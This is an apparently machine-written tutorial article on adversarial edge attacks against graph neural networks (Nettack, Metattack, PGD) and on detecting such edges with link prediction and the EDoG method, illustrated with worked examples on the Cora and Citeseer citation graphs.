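# Detecting Adversarial Edges in Graph Neural Networks Without Knowing the Attack

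## Graph neural networks and the task of finding adversarial edges

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations; in a social network, the nodes are users and the edges are friendships. Each node usually has a list of numbers that describe it, called features, and some nodes have a label that gives their class. Node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from the features, the edges and the few labels available.

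A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graph data. It computes the prediction for a node from the features of that node and nearby nodes. Using nearby nodes improves accuracy, but it also gives attackers another way to change the prediction. An attacker who cannot change a node's features may still be able to add an edge next to it, and sometimes one edge is enough to change the predicted class. An edge added for this purpose is called an adversarial edge. Defenders want to find these edges afterwards, but they seldom know how the attacker chose them.

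### The graph convolutional network

Most experiments on adversarial edges use the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Every layer applies the same rule:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

For a graph with $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ adds the identity matrix $I$, which gives every node an edge to itself so that its own features stay in the calculation. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, which are each node's degree (its number of edges) plus one. Each row of $H^{(l)}$ holds one node's numbers at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$. $W^{(l)}$ contains the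 weights that training adjusts. $\sigma$ is a non-linearity, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

What the rule does to one node is fairly simple. The weights turn each node's numbers into new ones, and the matrix in front then replaces every row with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. A neighbour $u$ of node $v$ enters that sum with weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where $d$ stands for degree. The standard version has two layers:

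$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Softmax turns each row into class probabilities. Because the network averages over neighbours twice, a node's prediction also depends on nodes two steps away, so an edge can affect a node it does not touch. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class, summed over the labelled nodes. The unlabelled nodes and their edges remain in the graph during training.

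Two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, appear throughout this literature. In Kipf and Welling's version, Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 7 subject classes and 1,433 features per paper; Citeseer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 links, 6 classes and 3,703 features. The features record which words occur in a paper. Only 20 papers per class are labeled for training, for a total of 140 in Cora and 120 in Citeseer. Both graphs are sparse, with an average of four links per paper in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer.

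### Why one edge can be enough

In the simplest case, a graph neural network has one layer and one value per node. It averages each node's value with those of its neighbours, and predicts class A if the average is positive and class B if it is negative. An attacker wants to change the predicted class of a target node. The target and its two neighbours each have the value +1, so the average is 1 and the prediction is A. If the attacker adds an edge from the target to a node with value −1, the average falls to (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and the prediction is still A. If the new edge leads to a node with value −4 instead, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/4 = −0.25 and the prediction changes to B, although the target's own value is still +1.

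By the same arithmetic, nodes with few neighbours are more at risk. If the target has $d$ neighbours, all at +1, a single new neighbour must score below $-(d+1)$ to flip it. This threshold is −3 with two neighbours and −21 with twenty. In a real GCN, the new neighbour's weight also shrinks as its own degree grows, so other things being equal, an attacker does better to attach a node with few edges.

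Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, explain this using robust statistics. The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push the result arbitrarily far. With $n$ clean inputs, the mean has a breakdown point of $1/(n+1)$, meaning that one added bad input is enough, while the median has a breakdown point of one half. Real features are bounded, however, so we cannot tell from the theory alone how often one edge suffices.

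Chen and colleagues therefore tried every possibility. They trained a two-layer GCN, took each node in turn as the target, and tested every change to a single edge touching it. Some added edge flipped the prediction for 79.57% of nodes on Cora and 84.66% on Citeseer. Deleting an edge worked for only 14.26% and 13.77%, and every node that a deletion could flip, an addition could flip too. (They used the largest connected piece of each graph, with 5,069 edges for Cora and 3,668 for Citeseer. This is a common choice, and one reason why edge counts differ from paper to paper.)

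Those figures come from exhaustive search, and practical attacks do less well. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) allowed six published attack algorithms a single edge each against a carefully tuned GCN on Cora. Between 26% and 32% of the targets were misclassified. This does not contradict the earlier, higher figure, because the algorithms only approximate the best edge and the 50 targets in each run deliberately included the ten correctly classified nodes with the most neighbours. High-degree nodes were hard to misclassify, much as the averaging example suggests.

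### The attacker's problem

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) gave an early formal statement of the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Leaving aside changes to features, and writing the goal as a loss in the way that later papers often do, the attacker solves

$$\max_{A'} \; L\left(f_\theta(A',X)_t,\; y_t\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} \left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right| \le \Delta$$

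Here $A$ describes the clean graph and $A'$ the attacked graph, $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $t$ is the target node, $y_t$ is its correct class, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The sum counts the changed edges, and the budget $\Delta$ is the largest number the attacker may change. Some attacks have no single target and maximise the loss over many nodes at once. Their budget is usually given as an attack rate, which is a share of all edges; 5% of Cora is 271 edges. Because an edge is either present or absent, the attacker cannot just follow a gradient in small steps, and algorithms such as Nettack differ mainly in how they handle this constraint.

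The timing of the change also matters. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, so $\theta$ stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the defender trains on the attacked graph, so $\theta$ depends on $A'$. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to anticipate the result of training, but it tends to do more damage. With a budget of one edge, the strongest attack in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark caused average misclassification rates of 27.76% when used for evasion and 32.48% when used for poisoning, across three citation graphs and four undefended models.

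*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that, in this setting, the nodes that need a prediction are already in the graph at training time. A defender who once held the clean graph could therefore counter evasion by storing the prediction for every node and returning it even if the edges later changed. This would give perfect robustness without reducing accuracy, so detection is a problem only for a defender who has no clean graph to go back to.

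Attacks on graphs like Cora also reduce homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class or have similar features. One common measure of homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lists a homophily of 0.81 for Cora, 0.74 for Citeseer and 0.24 for Chameleon, a graph of linked Wikipedia pages. When homophily is high, averaging over neighbours helps because they are mostly alike, and the most harmful edges are those that connect a node to dissimilar ones. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) shows, in theory and in experiments, that effective attacks on homophilous graphs make connected nodes less alike.

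Adversarial edges therefore leave a trace, but it can be faint. Cora has a homophily of 0.81, so roughly 1,000 of its clean edges already connect nodes of different classes. An attacker who adds five more raises that number by only half a percent, and the defender does not know the true class of most nodes.

### The defender's problem

*EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) defines the task from the defender's side. The defender has the attacked graph but no clean copy, since with one they could find the added edges by comparing the two edge lists. The defender also does not know the attack type, meaning which algorithm the attacker used, how many edges were added, which node was the target, what degree that node has, or whether the new edges touch it. From the attacked graph, the defender has to give every edge a suspicion score, which is higher when the edge looks more adversarial. The defender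 can then cut the edges that score above a threshold, or a person can inspect the highest-scoring edges.

Scoring the existing edges in a graph cannot reveal adversarial deletions, because deleted edges are no longer in it. To look for deletions, a defender would have to rank the pairs of nodes that have no edge, and Cora has about 3.66 million of them. Xu and colleagues concentrate on additions because they are usually easier to make and succeed more often. For example, an author can cite anyone in a new paper but cannot withdraw citations that others have made. The higher success rate of additions is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found by exhaustive search.

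Link prediction, which estimates how likely two nodes are to be connected given the rest of the graph, is an obvious source of suspicion scores. It is usually used to find missing edges, such as friends a social network might suggest to a user. A detector applies the same estimate to existing edges and treats unlikely ones as suspicious. The evidence may be shared neighbours, similar features or short paths between the two nodes, and formulas such as the Katz index summarise this evidence in one number.

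One problem is that the link predictor has to learn from the attacked graph, including its adversarial edges. Xu and colleagues reason that a few bad edges will barely affect what it learns, but they do not expect that to hold when the attacker adds many. Another problem is that an improbable edge is not necessarily adversarial. For example, a link predictor may assign a low probability to a legitimate citation of a statistics paper by a biology paper.

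### Measuring a detector with AUC

Xu et al. and Jo et al. both evaluate detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a random adversarial edge gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean edge, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a graph has five edges. The two adversarial edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three clean edges score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an adversarial edge with a clean one. The adversarial edge at 0.9 scores higher than all three clean edges, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than the clean edges at 0.3 and 0.1. The adversarial edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

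Jo and colleagues chose AUC because it depends only on the ranking and is not affected when clean edges vastly outnumber adversarial ones, but this can also make a detector look more useful than it is. If five adversarial edges were added to Cora, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 would on average score 543 clean edges above any given adversarial one. A defender who removed every edge down to that point would lose hundreds of genuine citations to catch a few false ones.

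### Three goals that papers often mix

A defender may want to detect that an attack has taken place, identify the edges the attacker added, or restore correct predictions. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, though papers often treat them as one problem.

To tell whether a graph was attacked, *Structack* (2021) proposes testing whether the original and changed graphs have the same distributions of node degrees and clustering coefficients (a node's clustering coefficient measures how many of its neighbours are also neighbours of each other). Such tests miss a lot, even though they use the original graph. Jo and colleagues tried four of them on Cora against an attacker who chose edges to keep the test statistic low. The statistics stayed near zero until the attack rate reached 5 to 12%, and none became significant below 10%, which on Cora is more than 500 added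 edges.

Attacks can be detected more reliably in some settings. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, studied models pretrained to work across many different graphs. They fitted a density test to the models' internal representations of clean inputs and used it to flag attacked ones. The test reached an AUC of 1.00 on two models and 0.66 on a third, but these values are for whole inputs, not individual edges. None of the corrective defences they tried proved effective. Even when the test detects an attack, a defender would not know where the input was altered or how to repair it.

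Accuracy can recover without anyone finding the adversarial edges. The most extreme case is in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, where GNNGuard, a defense that reduces the influence of suspicious edges, had zero misclassification under every attack on Chameleon because it had pruned every edge in the graph. Changes to the edges could no longer affect the classifier, but removing every edge does not distinguish adversarial edges from clean ones.

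A less drastic example is *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022), whose method adjusts the graph after training and improves a GCN's accuracy under attack. At an attack rate of 20% on a large citation graph, it removed 77% of the adversarial edges, but also 30% of the existing ones. Because clean edges far outnumber adversarial ones, it must have removed more clean edges than adversarial edges. Other defenses leave the edges alone and replace the mean with a more robust aggregate. Chen and colleagues used the median, and work on the idea continues in *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026). Such a network may classify well on an attacked graph, but it does not identify which edges are suspicious.

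Xu and colleagues say a list of the adversarial edges is useful in practice because, in a social network, it can be used to identify the user who made them.

### Network intrusion detection

This difference matters in computer security. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) represents a company network as a graph whose nodes are hosts and whose edges are flows, each a record of one communication between two hosts. A GNN labels each flow as benign or malicious. The attacker controls a machine inside the network and wants its malicious flows to be labeled benign. The attacker cannot alter the detector or see its output, but can open ordinary-looking connections to random hosts, which add new edges around the malicious ones. The defender knows neither the attacker's strategy nor which machines are compromised.

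On clean data, the detector caught all the test traffic of a botnet called Menti, but once the attacker added benign flows as decoys, the detection rate fell to an average of 0.027 over the attack sizes tested. Galli and colleagues then trained the detector further on a graph with added copies of benign flows, reattached to hosts with very few connections, and the average rose to 0.926. That was their best case, and the added training flows resemble the attack. Galli and colleagues caution that such training generally helps only against attacks similar to its examples.

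Their method restores the detector's accuracy but does not identify the decoy flows. An administrator who could identify those flows would also learn which machine sent them.

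## How attackers choose which edges to change

On Cora, an attacker with a budget of one edge can try each of the roughly 3.66 million pairs of nodes, but a budget of five allows about 5 × 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to check. Practical attacks therefore have to estimate which changes will do the most harm.

Four attacks from 2018 and 2019 introduced the main ways to choose which edges to change. Researchers have since built stronger ones, especially against particular defenses, but the early attacks remain standard test cases. For example, *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses two of them, Nettack and Metattack.

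### Dai and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, consider an attacker who can query the classifier but sees only the class it predicts. The attacker looks for a changed graph $G'$ that solves

$$\max_{G'} \; \mathbb{1}\left[f(G',t) \neq y_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{I}(G,G',t)=1$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier $f$ misclassifies the target node $t$ and 0 otherwise. The constraint $\mathcal{I}$ requires that the target's true class stays the same. Nobody can check this directly on a real graph, so Dai and colleagues use a simpler rule that lets the attacker change at most $m$ edges, all close to the target.

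The attacker treats the attack as a game of $m$ moves, each of which adds or deletes one edge. The only reward comes after the last move, and it is +1 if the classifier misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't. A function $Q$ estimates the final reward that each possible move will lead to, and the attacker makes the move with the highest estimate. Training improves $Q$ by trial and error, a method known as Q-learning.

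Scoring every pair of nodes at every move would be slow, so Dai and colleagues split each move into two steps. One function picks the edge's first node, and a second picks the other node given the first. On Cora, this takes about 5,400 evaluations per move instead of 7.3 million. Both functions are graph neural networks. The attacker uses the same two for every target, so it can apply them to targets it has never queried.

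The node classification experiments were narrower than the method allows, because the attacker could delete only one edge, within two steps of the target. Across 1,000 test nodes in Cora, this lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%. Exhaustive search lowered it to 70.7% and random deletion to 78.5%. On another 500 nodes, which the attacker could not query, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%. A much simpler attack that follows the classifier's gradients did about as well on the first set (71.3%), so the main advantage of reinforcement learning here is that it needs less access to the classifier.

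Dai and colleagues deleted only one edge because they worried that deleting more could change the target's true class. Their tests added no edges, so anyone using this attack to test a detector of added edges has to let it add them.

### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to change the prediction for one target node, even if the defender retrains the classifier on the attacked graph. If $c_0$ is the target's original class, the attacker solves

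$$\max_{A'} \; \max_{c \neq c_0} \left( \ln Z^*_{t,c} - \ln Z^*_{t,c_0} \right), \qquad Z^* = f_{\theta^*}(A',X), \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A', X)$$

The difference in the first bracket becomes positive when another class scores higher than $c_0$. The optimization is a poisoning problem and very hard to solve exactly. Nettack avoids this by training a surrogate model once, on the clean graph, and keeping its weights fixed while choosing edges.

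The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between its layers. The two weight matrices then merge into one matrix $W$, and the class scores before softmax are $\hat{A}^2XW$. The product $C = XW$ gives every node a score for each class based on its own features, and the entry $[\hat{A}^2]_{tu}$ is the weight of node $u$'s scores in the prediction for node $t$.

Nettack then chooses edges greedily:

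1. It lists the pairs of nodes that the attacker may change, and drops those that would alter the graph's degree distribution too much.
2. For each remaining pair, it calculates how far another class would lead $c_0$ in the surrogate if the pair gained or lost its edge.
3. It makes the change with the highest value, and repeats the process until it has spent the budget.

A small example shows what the second step measures. Each node has a single number, its score for the wrong class minus its score for the right one. The target and its only neighbour both have −1, so the surrogate's output for the target is −1 and the prediction is right. The attacker can link the target to node $b$, which has a value of 3 and one neighbour with the same value, or to node $c$, which has a value of 4 and one neighbour with −1. The link to $b$ would raise the output to about 0.35, and the link to $c$ to about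 0.02. Either would flip the prediction, but Nettack chooses $b$, which raises the output more because the new neighbour's own neighbour also affects it.

Changing one edge affects few entries of $\hat{A}^2$, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each of them in constant time. This makes it practical to score thousands of candidate edges exactly. Nettack can also change node features, and it scores those changes on the same scale.

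In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target node and changes its edges. In an indirect attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, the attacker controls other nodes and changes their edges. A defender who suspects a particular node may therefore need to look beyond its own edges to find those responsible for its wrong prediction.

The original experiments used Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links in its largest connected component. The attack budget was the target's degree plus two, and the GCN trained on the attacked graph. Without an attack, it classified 90% of the targets correctly. A direct attack on edges and features reduced this to 1%, and an indirect attack through five neighbours reduced it to 67%. Linking the target to random nodes of other classes was more damaging than the indirect attack, reducing accuracy to 61%.

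The degree test in the first step compares two lists of degrees, one from the clean graph and one from the attacked graph. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ roughly follows a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$. Nettack estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least $d_{\min}$:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

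It does this for each list and for the two combined, and calculates

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\,\ell(\text{clean}) + \ell(\text{attacked}) - \ell(\text{combined})\,\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a list under its own fitted power law. (Zügner and colleagues later corrected a sign in their published formula for $\ell$.) If one power law describes both lists as well as two separate ones do, $\Lambda$ is close to zero. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. This is strict: two independent samples from the same power law would exceed that value 95% of the time.

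### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, presented an attack on the whole graph instead of one node. Metattack tries to make a classifier trained on the attacked graph as inaccurate as possible on all the unlabelled nodes:

$$\max_{A'} \; L_{\text{self}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A',X)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A',X)\right)$$

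This problem has two levels because the attacker's choice of edges (the outer level) must account for the training that follows (the inner level). The attacker does not know the true classes of the unlabelled nodes, so a surrogate trained on the clean graph first predicts them. $L_{\text{self}}$ is the loss against those predictions.

Nettack holds the weights fixed, but Metattack works out how they would change. Its surrogate is nearly the same as Nettack's and learns by gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$:

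$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta_k}(A',X)\right)$$

Every training step uses $A'$, so if entries of $A'$ may take values between 0 and 1, the final weights are a differentiable function of the graph. Metattack differentiates through all the training steps (100 in the original experiments) to get the meta-gradient, which has one number $g_{uv}$ for each pair of nodes. $g_{uv}$ estimates how much the loss after training would rise if $A'_{uv}$ rose slightly.

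The attack then gives each pair the score $g_{uv}(1-2A'_{uv})$. The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, because deleting an edge lowers its entry from 1 to 0. Metattack changes the pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats. A 5% budget on Cora-ML requires about 400 rounds of training. The scores are also less exact than Nettack's, since a gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change and an edge is always added or deleted whole.

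At that budget, the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer it rose from 28.5% to 34.6%, and the GCN became less accurate than a simple model that ignores the edges.

In another test, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained one model on the clean graph and another on the attacked graph, and swapped their weights. The weights trained on the clean graph still gave 83% accuracy on the attacked graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. The weights trained on the attacked graph gave only about 50% accuracy, even on the clean graph. Most of the damage therefore happens during training, and a detector designed to find edges that mislead an already trained classifier could miss many of Metattack's edges.

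### Projected gradient descent

Nettack and Metattack choose one edge at a time, and an early choice may turn out to be a poor one once the attacker has made others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead optimise all possible changes together. They give each pair of nodes a variable $s_{uv}$, which is 1 if the attacker changes the pair and 0 if not, so that

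$$A'_{uv} = A_{uv} + (1-2A_{uv})\,s_{uv}$$

They then relax the problem by letting each variable take any value between 0 and 1:

$$\max_{s} \; \sum_{i} L\left(f_\theta(A',X)_i,\, y_i\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} s_{uv} \le \Delta, \quad 0 \le s_{uv} \le 1$$

The attacker can now follow the gradient in small steps. A step may push some values outside the range or the total over the budget, so after each step the attacker moves $s$ to the nearest point that satisfies both constraints, which is called projection. The attacker first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is still over budget, the attacker returns to the unclipped values, subtracts the same number $\mu$ from each, and clips again, choosing $\mu$ so that the total equals $\Delta$. Suppose the budget is one edge and a step produces the values 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3. Subtracting $\mu = 0.45$ and clipping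 gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1.

After 200 such steps the variables are still fractions, but the attacker must either change an edge or leave it alone. Xu, Chen and colleagues treat each value as the probability of changing that edge and draw 20 random sets of changes. They discard the sets that exceed the budget and keep the most harmful of the rest. In the example, a draw would contain only the first edge 56% of the time. It would contain both the first and the second 19% of the time, which exceeds the budget of one edge.

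Changing 5% of the edges raised the error rate of a GCN with fixed weights from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora. On Citeseer, a version of the attack with a different loss raised it from 28.9% to 37.1%. Metattack reached only 22.7% and 31.2% in this setting, but it was designed for classifiers that are retrained. Xu, Chen and colleagues also built a version for that case, which alternates between updating the weights and updating $s$. This version did slightly better than Metattack on Cora and slightly worse on Citeseer.

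Later tests support using PGD mainly for evasion. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that PGD was almost always the strongest evasion attack on a whole graph. For poisoning, Metattack and Meta-PGD, which combines PGD with Metattack's gradients, worked best. PGD optimizes fractional edge changes, which can become less effective when converted to whole ones. It also needs a variable for every pair of nodes, which becomes impractical on large graphs.

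### What the chosen edges have in common

Attackers that can both add and delete edges mostly add them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, observed this in every attack they tested on single nodes, including Nettack. Zügner and Günnemann found that 81% of Metattack's edge changes to Cora-ML were additions. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that most changes were additions against every model they attacked, though deletions were more common in attacks on single nodes than in attacks on the whole graph.

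The added edges usually join nodes with different features. Wu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two nodes share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two papers each contain 20 of the listed words and share four, their similarity is 4/36, or 0.11. In one example, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours by deleting the edge to a neighbour with a similarity of 0.113 and adding edges to two nodes that shared no features with the target. Even that neighbour's similarity was low, because papers contain few of the listed words. A detector therefore has to separate low similarities from very low ones.

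The added edges also tend to join nodes of different classes. This was true of 88% of Metattack's additions, while 80% of its deletions removed edges within a class. The 88% is far higher than the share among the clean edges of a homophilous graph, but close to what chance would produce. If the seven classes of Cora-ML were equally large, about 86% of random pairs would have different classes. A difference in class therefore helps to separate an added edge from a genuine citation, but is a poor guide to how harmful the edge is. Zügner and Günnemann tested a simple attack that knows every true class, deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them at random. When it changed 5% of edges, it raised the GCN's error rate only to 18.0%, compared with 24.5% for Metattack.

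Nettack and Metattack may choose similar edges partly because they use almost the same surrogate. *DeepInsight* (2021) derives an approximation in which Metattack's score for a node pair depends on how $\hat{A}^2C$ changes with that edge. Nettack evaluates the same quantity, so the two attacks are not independent tests of a detector.

Evidence is mixed on where in the graph the changed edges lie. Zügner and Günnemann compared the edges Metattack added with those in the original graph by path length, degree and betweenness (how many shortest paths run through an edge). They found no clear separation, only a slight tendency to connect distant nodes with few edges. By contrast, *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* reports clearly higher average betweenness and closeness for changed edges, and recommends such measures for detection. But averages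 can differ even when changed and unchanged edges overlap too much to tell individual edges apart. The comparison also includes randomly changed edges, and a random edge often creates a shortcut between distant parts of a graph whether or not it harms the classifier.

The budget and the target's degree affect how an attacker spreads the edges. With Nettack's usual budget of the target's degree plus two, an attacker who only adds edges leaves the target with more adversarial neighbours than clean ones. A detector then cannot treat the majority of the target's neighbours as normal, although a sudden cluster of unlike neighbours is itself a clue. Metattack and PGD can spread hundreds of adversarial edges over the graph, so a given node may have only one.

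High-degree targets were slightly harder for Nettack, even though its budget grew with the degree. After the attack, 5% of targets with more than 100 edges were still classified correctly, compared with 0.3% of those with one to five. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that if the budget is a fixed share of the target's degree, attacks succeed about equally often at every degree. They also found no evidence for the common assumption that attacks on the whole graph cause errors mainly at low-degree nodes.

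Some edges in an attack do little harm. Nettack keeps changing edges within its budget after the prediction has changed, and tests of detectors count these extra edges as adversarial too. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that most research has measured the success of whole attacks and paid less attention to the strength of each change, and proposes a separate measure of that strength.

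These patterns come largely from attacks on undefended classifiers, and an attacker who knows the defense can choose edges that don't fit them. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked GNNGuard, which weights edges by feature similarity, the strongest attacks joined nodes with very similar features.

### Are a few changed edges unnoticeable?

Papers on these attacks often describe the changes as unnoticeable. The idea comes from image classification, where an attacker can alter every pixel so slightly that a person sees no difference. Nobody can check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, so researchers use substitutes such as a small budget or Nettack's degree test, but neither guarantees much. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges could rewire a whole graph without changing any node's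 degree.

They also raise a more basic objection. An altered image of a cat still shows a cat, but a node's edges are part of the evidence for its class. If an attacker replaces most of a node's neighbours, the new prediction may be correct. Gosch and colleagues therefore add a reference classifier $g$, which stands for the true class. An attacked graph $G'$ counts as adversarial for the classifier $f$ at node $t$ only if

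$$f(G)_t = g(G)_t, \qquad g(G')_t = g(G)_t, \qquad f(G')_t \neq g(G)_t$$

In words, $f$ was right before the attack, the true class has not changed, and $f$ is now wrong. If the true class has changed and $f$ still gives the old answer, $f$ is called over-robust.

Real graphs come with no such $g$, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs. Each had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with edge probabilities of 0.63% within a class and 0.15% between classes, chosen to resemble Cora. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could calculate each node's most likely class from its features and edges, and they used this as $g$.

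A few edges matter so much because an edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes. Each neighbour therefore multiplies the odds that a node belongs to that neighbour's class by 4.2. A typical node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, which makes the odds about 18 to 1 in favour of its own class. Two added edges to the other class bring the odds down to even, and a third makes them about 4 to 1 against, at which point only the node's features can outweigh its edges.

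The table gives the share of nodes whose most likely class changed when Gosch and colleagues added edges to nodes of the other class. The columns differ in how informative the features are, measured by the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the features.

| Edges added to the node | Features alone: 68.4% accurate | Features alone: 92.6% accurate | Features alone: 99.3% accurate |
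|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Degree + 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row is the budget from Nettack's original experiments. If Cora-ML resembled the graphs in the first column, many of Nettack's successes there would not count as errors under this definition. It is uncertain how close the resemblance is, since Cora-ML has seven classes and no known $g$. Gosch and colleagues do not dismiss the attacks, however, since the same budgets also allowed changes that were adversarial in their strict sense. When the attack was strong, their definition also ranked classifiers in the same order as the usual one.

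What a defender should do depends largely on whether the new edges are genuine. If a social network user really has joined a new circle of friends, the changed prediction may be right and there is nothing to remove. But if someone has forged citations to a statistics paper, the paper is still about statistics, and a prediction of biology is wrong even if it is the best guess from the graph. A more robust classifier is little help here because it would also ignore genuine edges that provide the same evidence, so the defender has to find out which citations are false.

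## EDoG: link prediction, a generative model and outlier detection combined

Xu and colleagues submitted the first version of EDoG, their detector for unknown attack types, in 2018 under the title *Characterizing Malicious Edges targeting on Graph Neural Networks*. They released a revision in December 2022 and presented it at a conference on trustworthy machine learning in February 2023. In a survey of the field, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) call the 2018 version the first work to detect adversarial examples on graphs.

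EDoG combines a link predictor (LinkPred), a generative model (GraphGenDetect), and an outlier detector. The first two look for edges that are improbable given the rest of the graph. The outlier detector looks for nodes whose neighbours have an unusual mix of classes, which can happen when an attacker adds many edges to one node.

### Using link prediction to find false links

Many link predictors start from the neighbours that two nodes share. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, compare a number of formulas, including these:

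$$\text{common neighbours}(u,v) = |\Gamma(u) \cap \Gamma(v)|$$

$$\text{Adamic–Adar}(u,v) = \sum_{z \in \Gamma(u) \cap \Gamma(v)} \frac{1}{\ln |\Gamma(z)|}$$

$$\text{Katz}(u,v) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty} \beta^{\ell}\, P_\ell(u,v)$$

Here $\Gamma(u)$ is the set of neighbours of node $u$, and $P_\ell(u,v)$ is the number of paths of length $\ell$ between $u$ and $v$.

The Adamic–Adar score gives more weight to shared neighbours that have few links. Suppose two papers share two neighbours, one with 5 links and one with 100. They have a common-neighbours score of 2 and an Adamic–Adar score of 1/ln 5 + 1/ln 100 = 0.84, about three quarters of which comes from the neighbour with 5 links. The weighting makes sense because two papers that both cite an obscure result are more likely to be related than two that both cite a famous survey.

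The Katz index also counts longer paths, but the small constant $\beta$ gives them less weight. If $\beta$ is 0.05, a path of length two adds 0.0025 and a path of length three adds 0.000125, so 20 paths of length three count as much as one shared neighbour. The scores for all pairs are the entries of the matrix $(I-\beta A)^{-1} - I$, provided $\beta$ is small enough for the sum to converge.

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested their formulas on five networks of physicists who had written papers together. They used collaborations from 1994–1996 to predict new ones in 1997–1999. Several formulas did 40 to 50 times better than random guessing, but random guesses were right less than 0.5% of the time, so most predictions were still wrong.

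Rattigan and Jensen (2005), in *The Case For Anomalous Link Discovery*, attributed this kind of poor performance to the huge imbalance between pairs that form a link and pairs that do not. They proposed using the same models to look for existing links that seem out of place. On Cora, that means ranking 5,429 edges instead of 3.66 million pairs. They found that even simple models that are poor at link prediction can find such links quite well, although their demonstration was qualitative.

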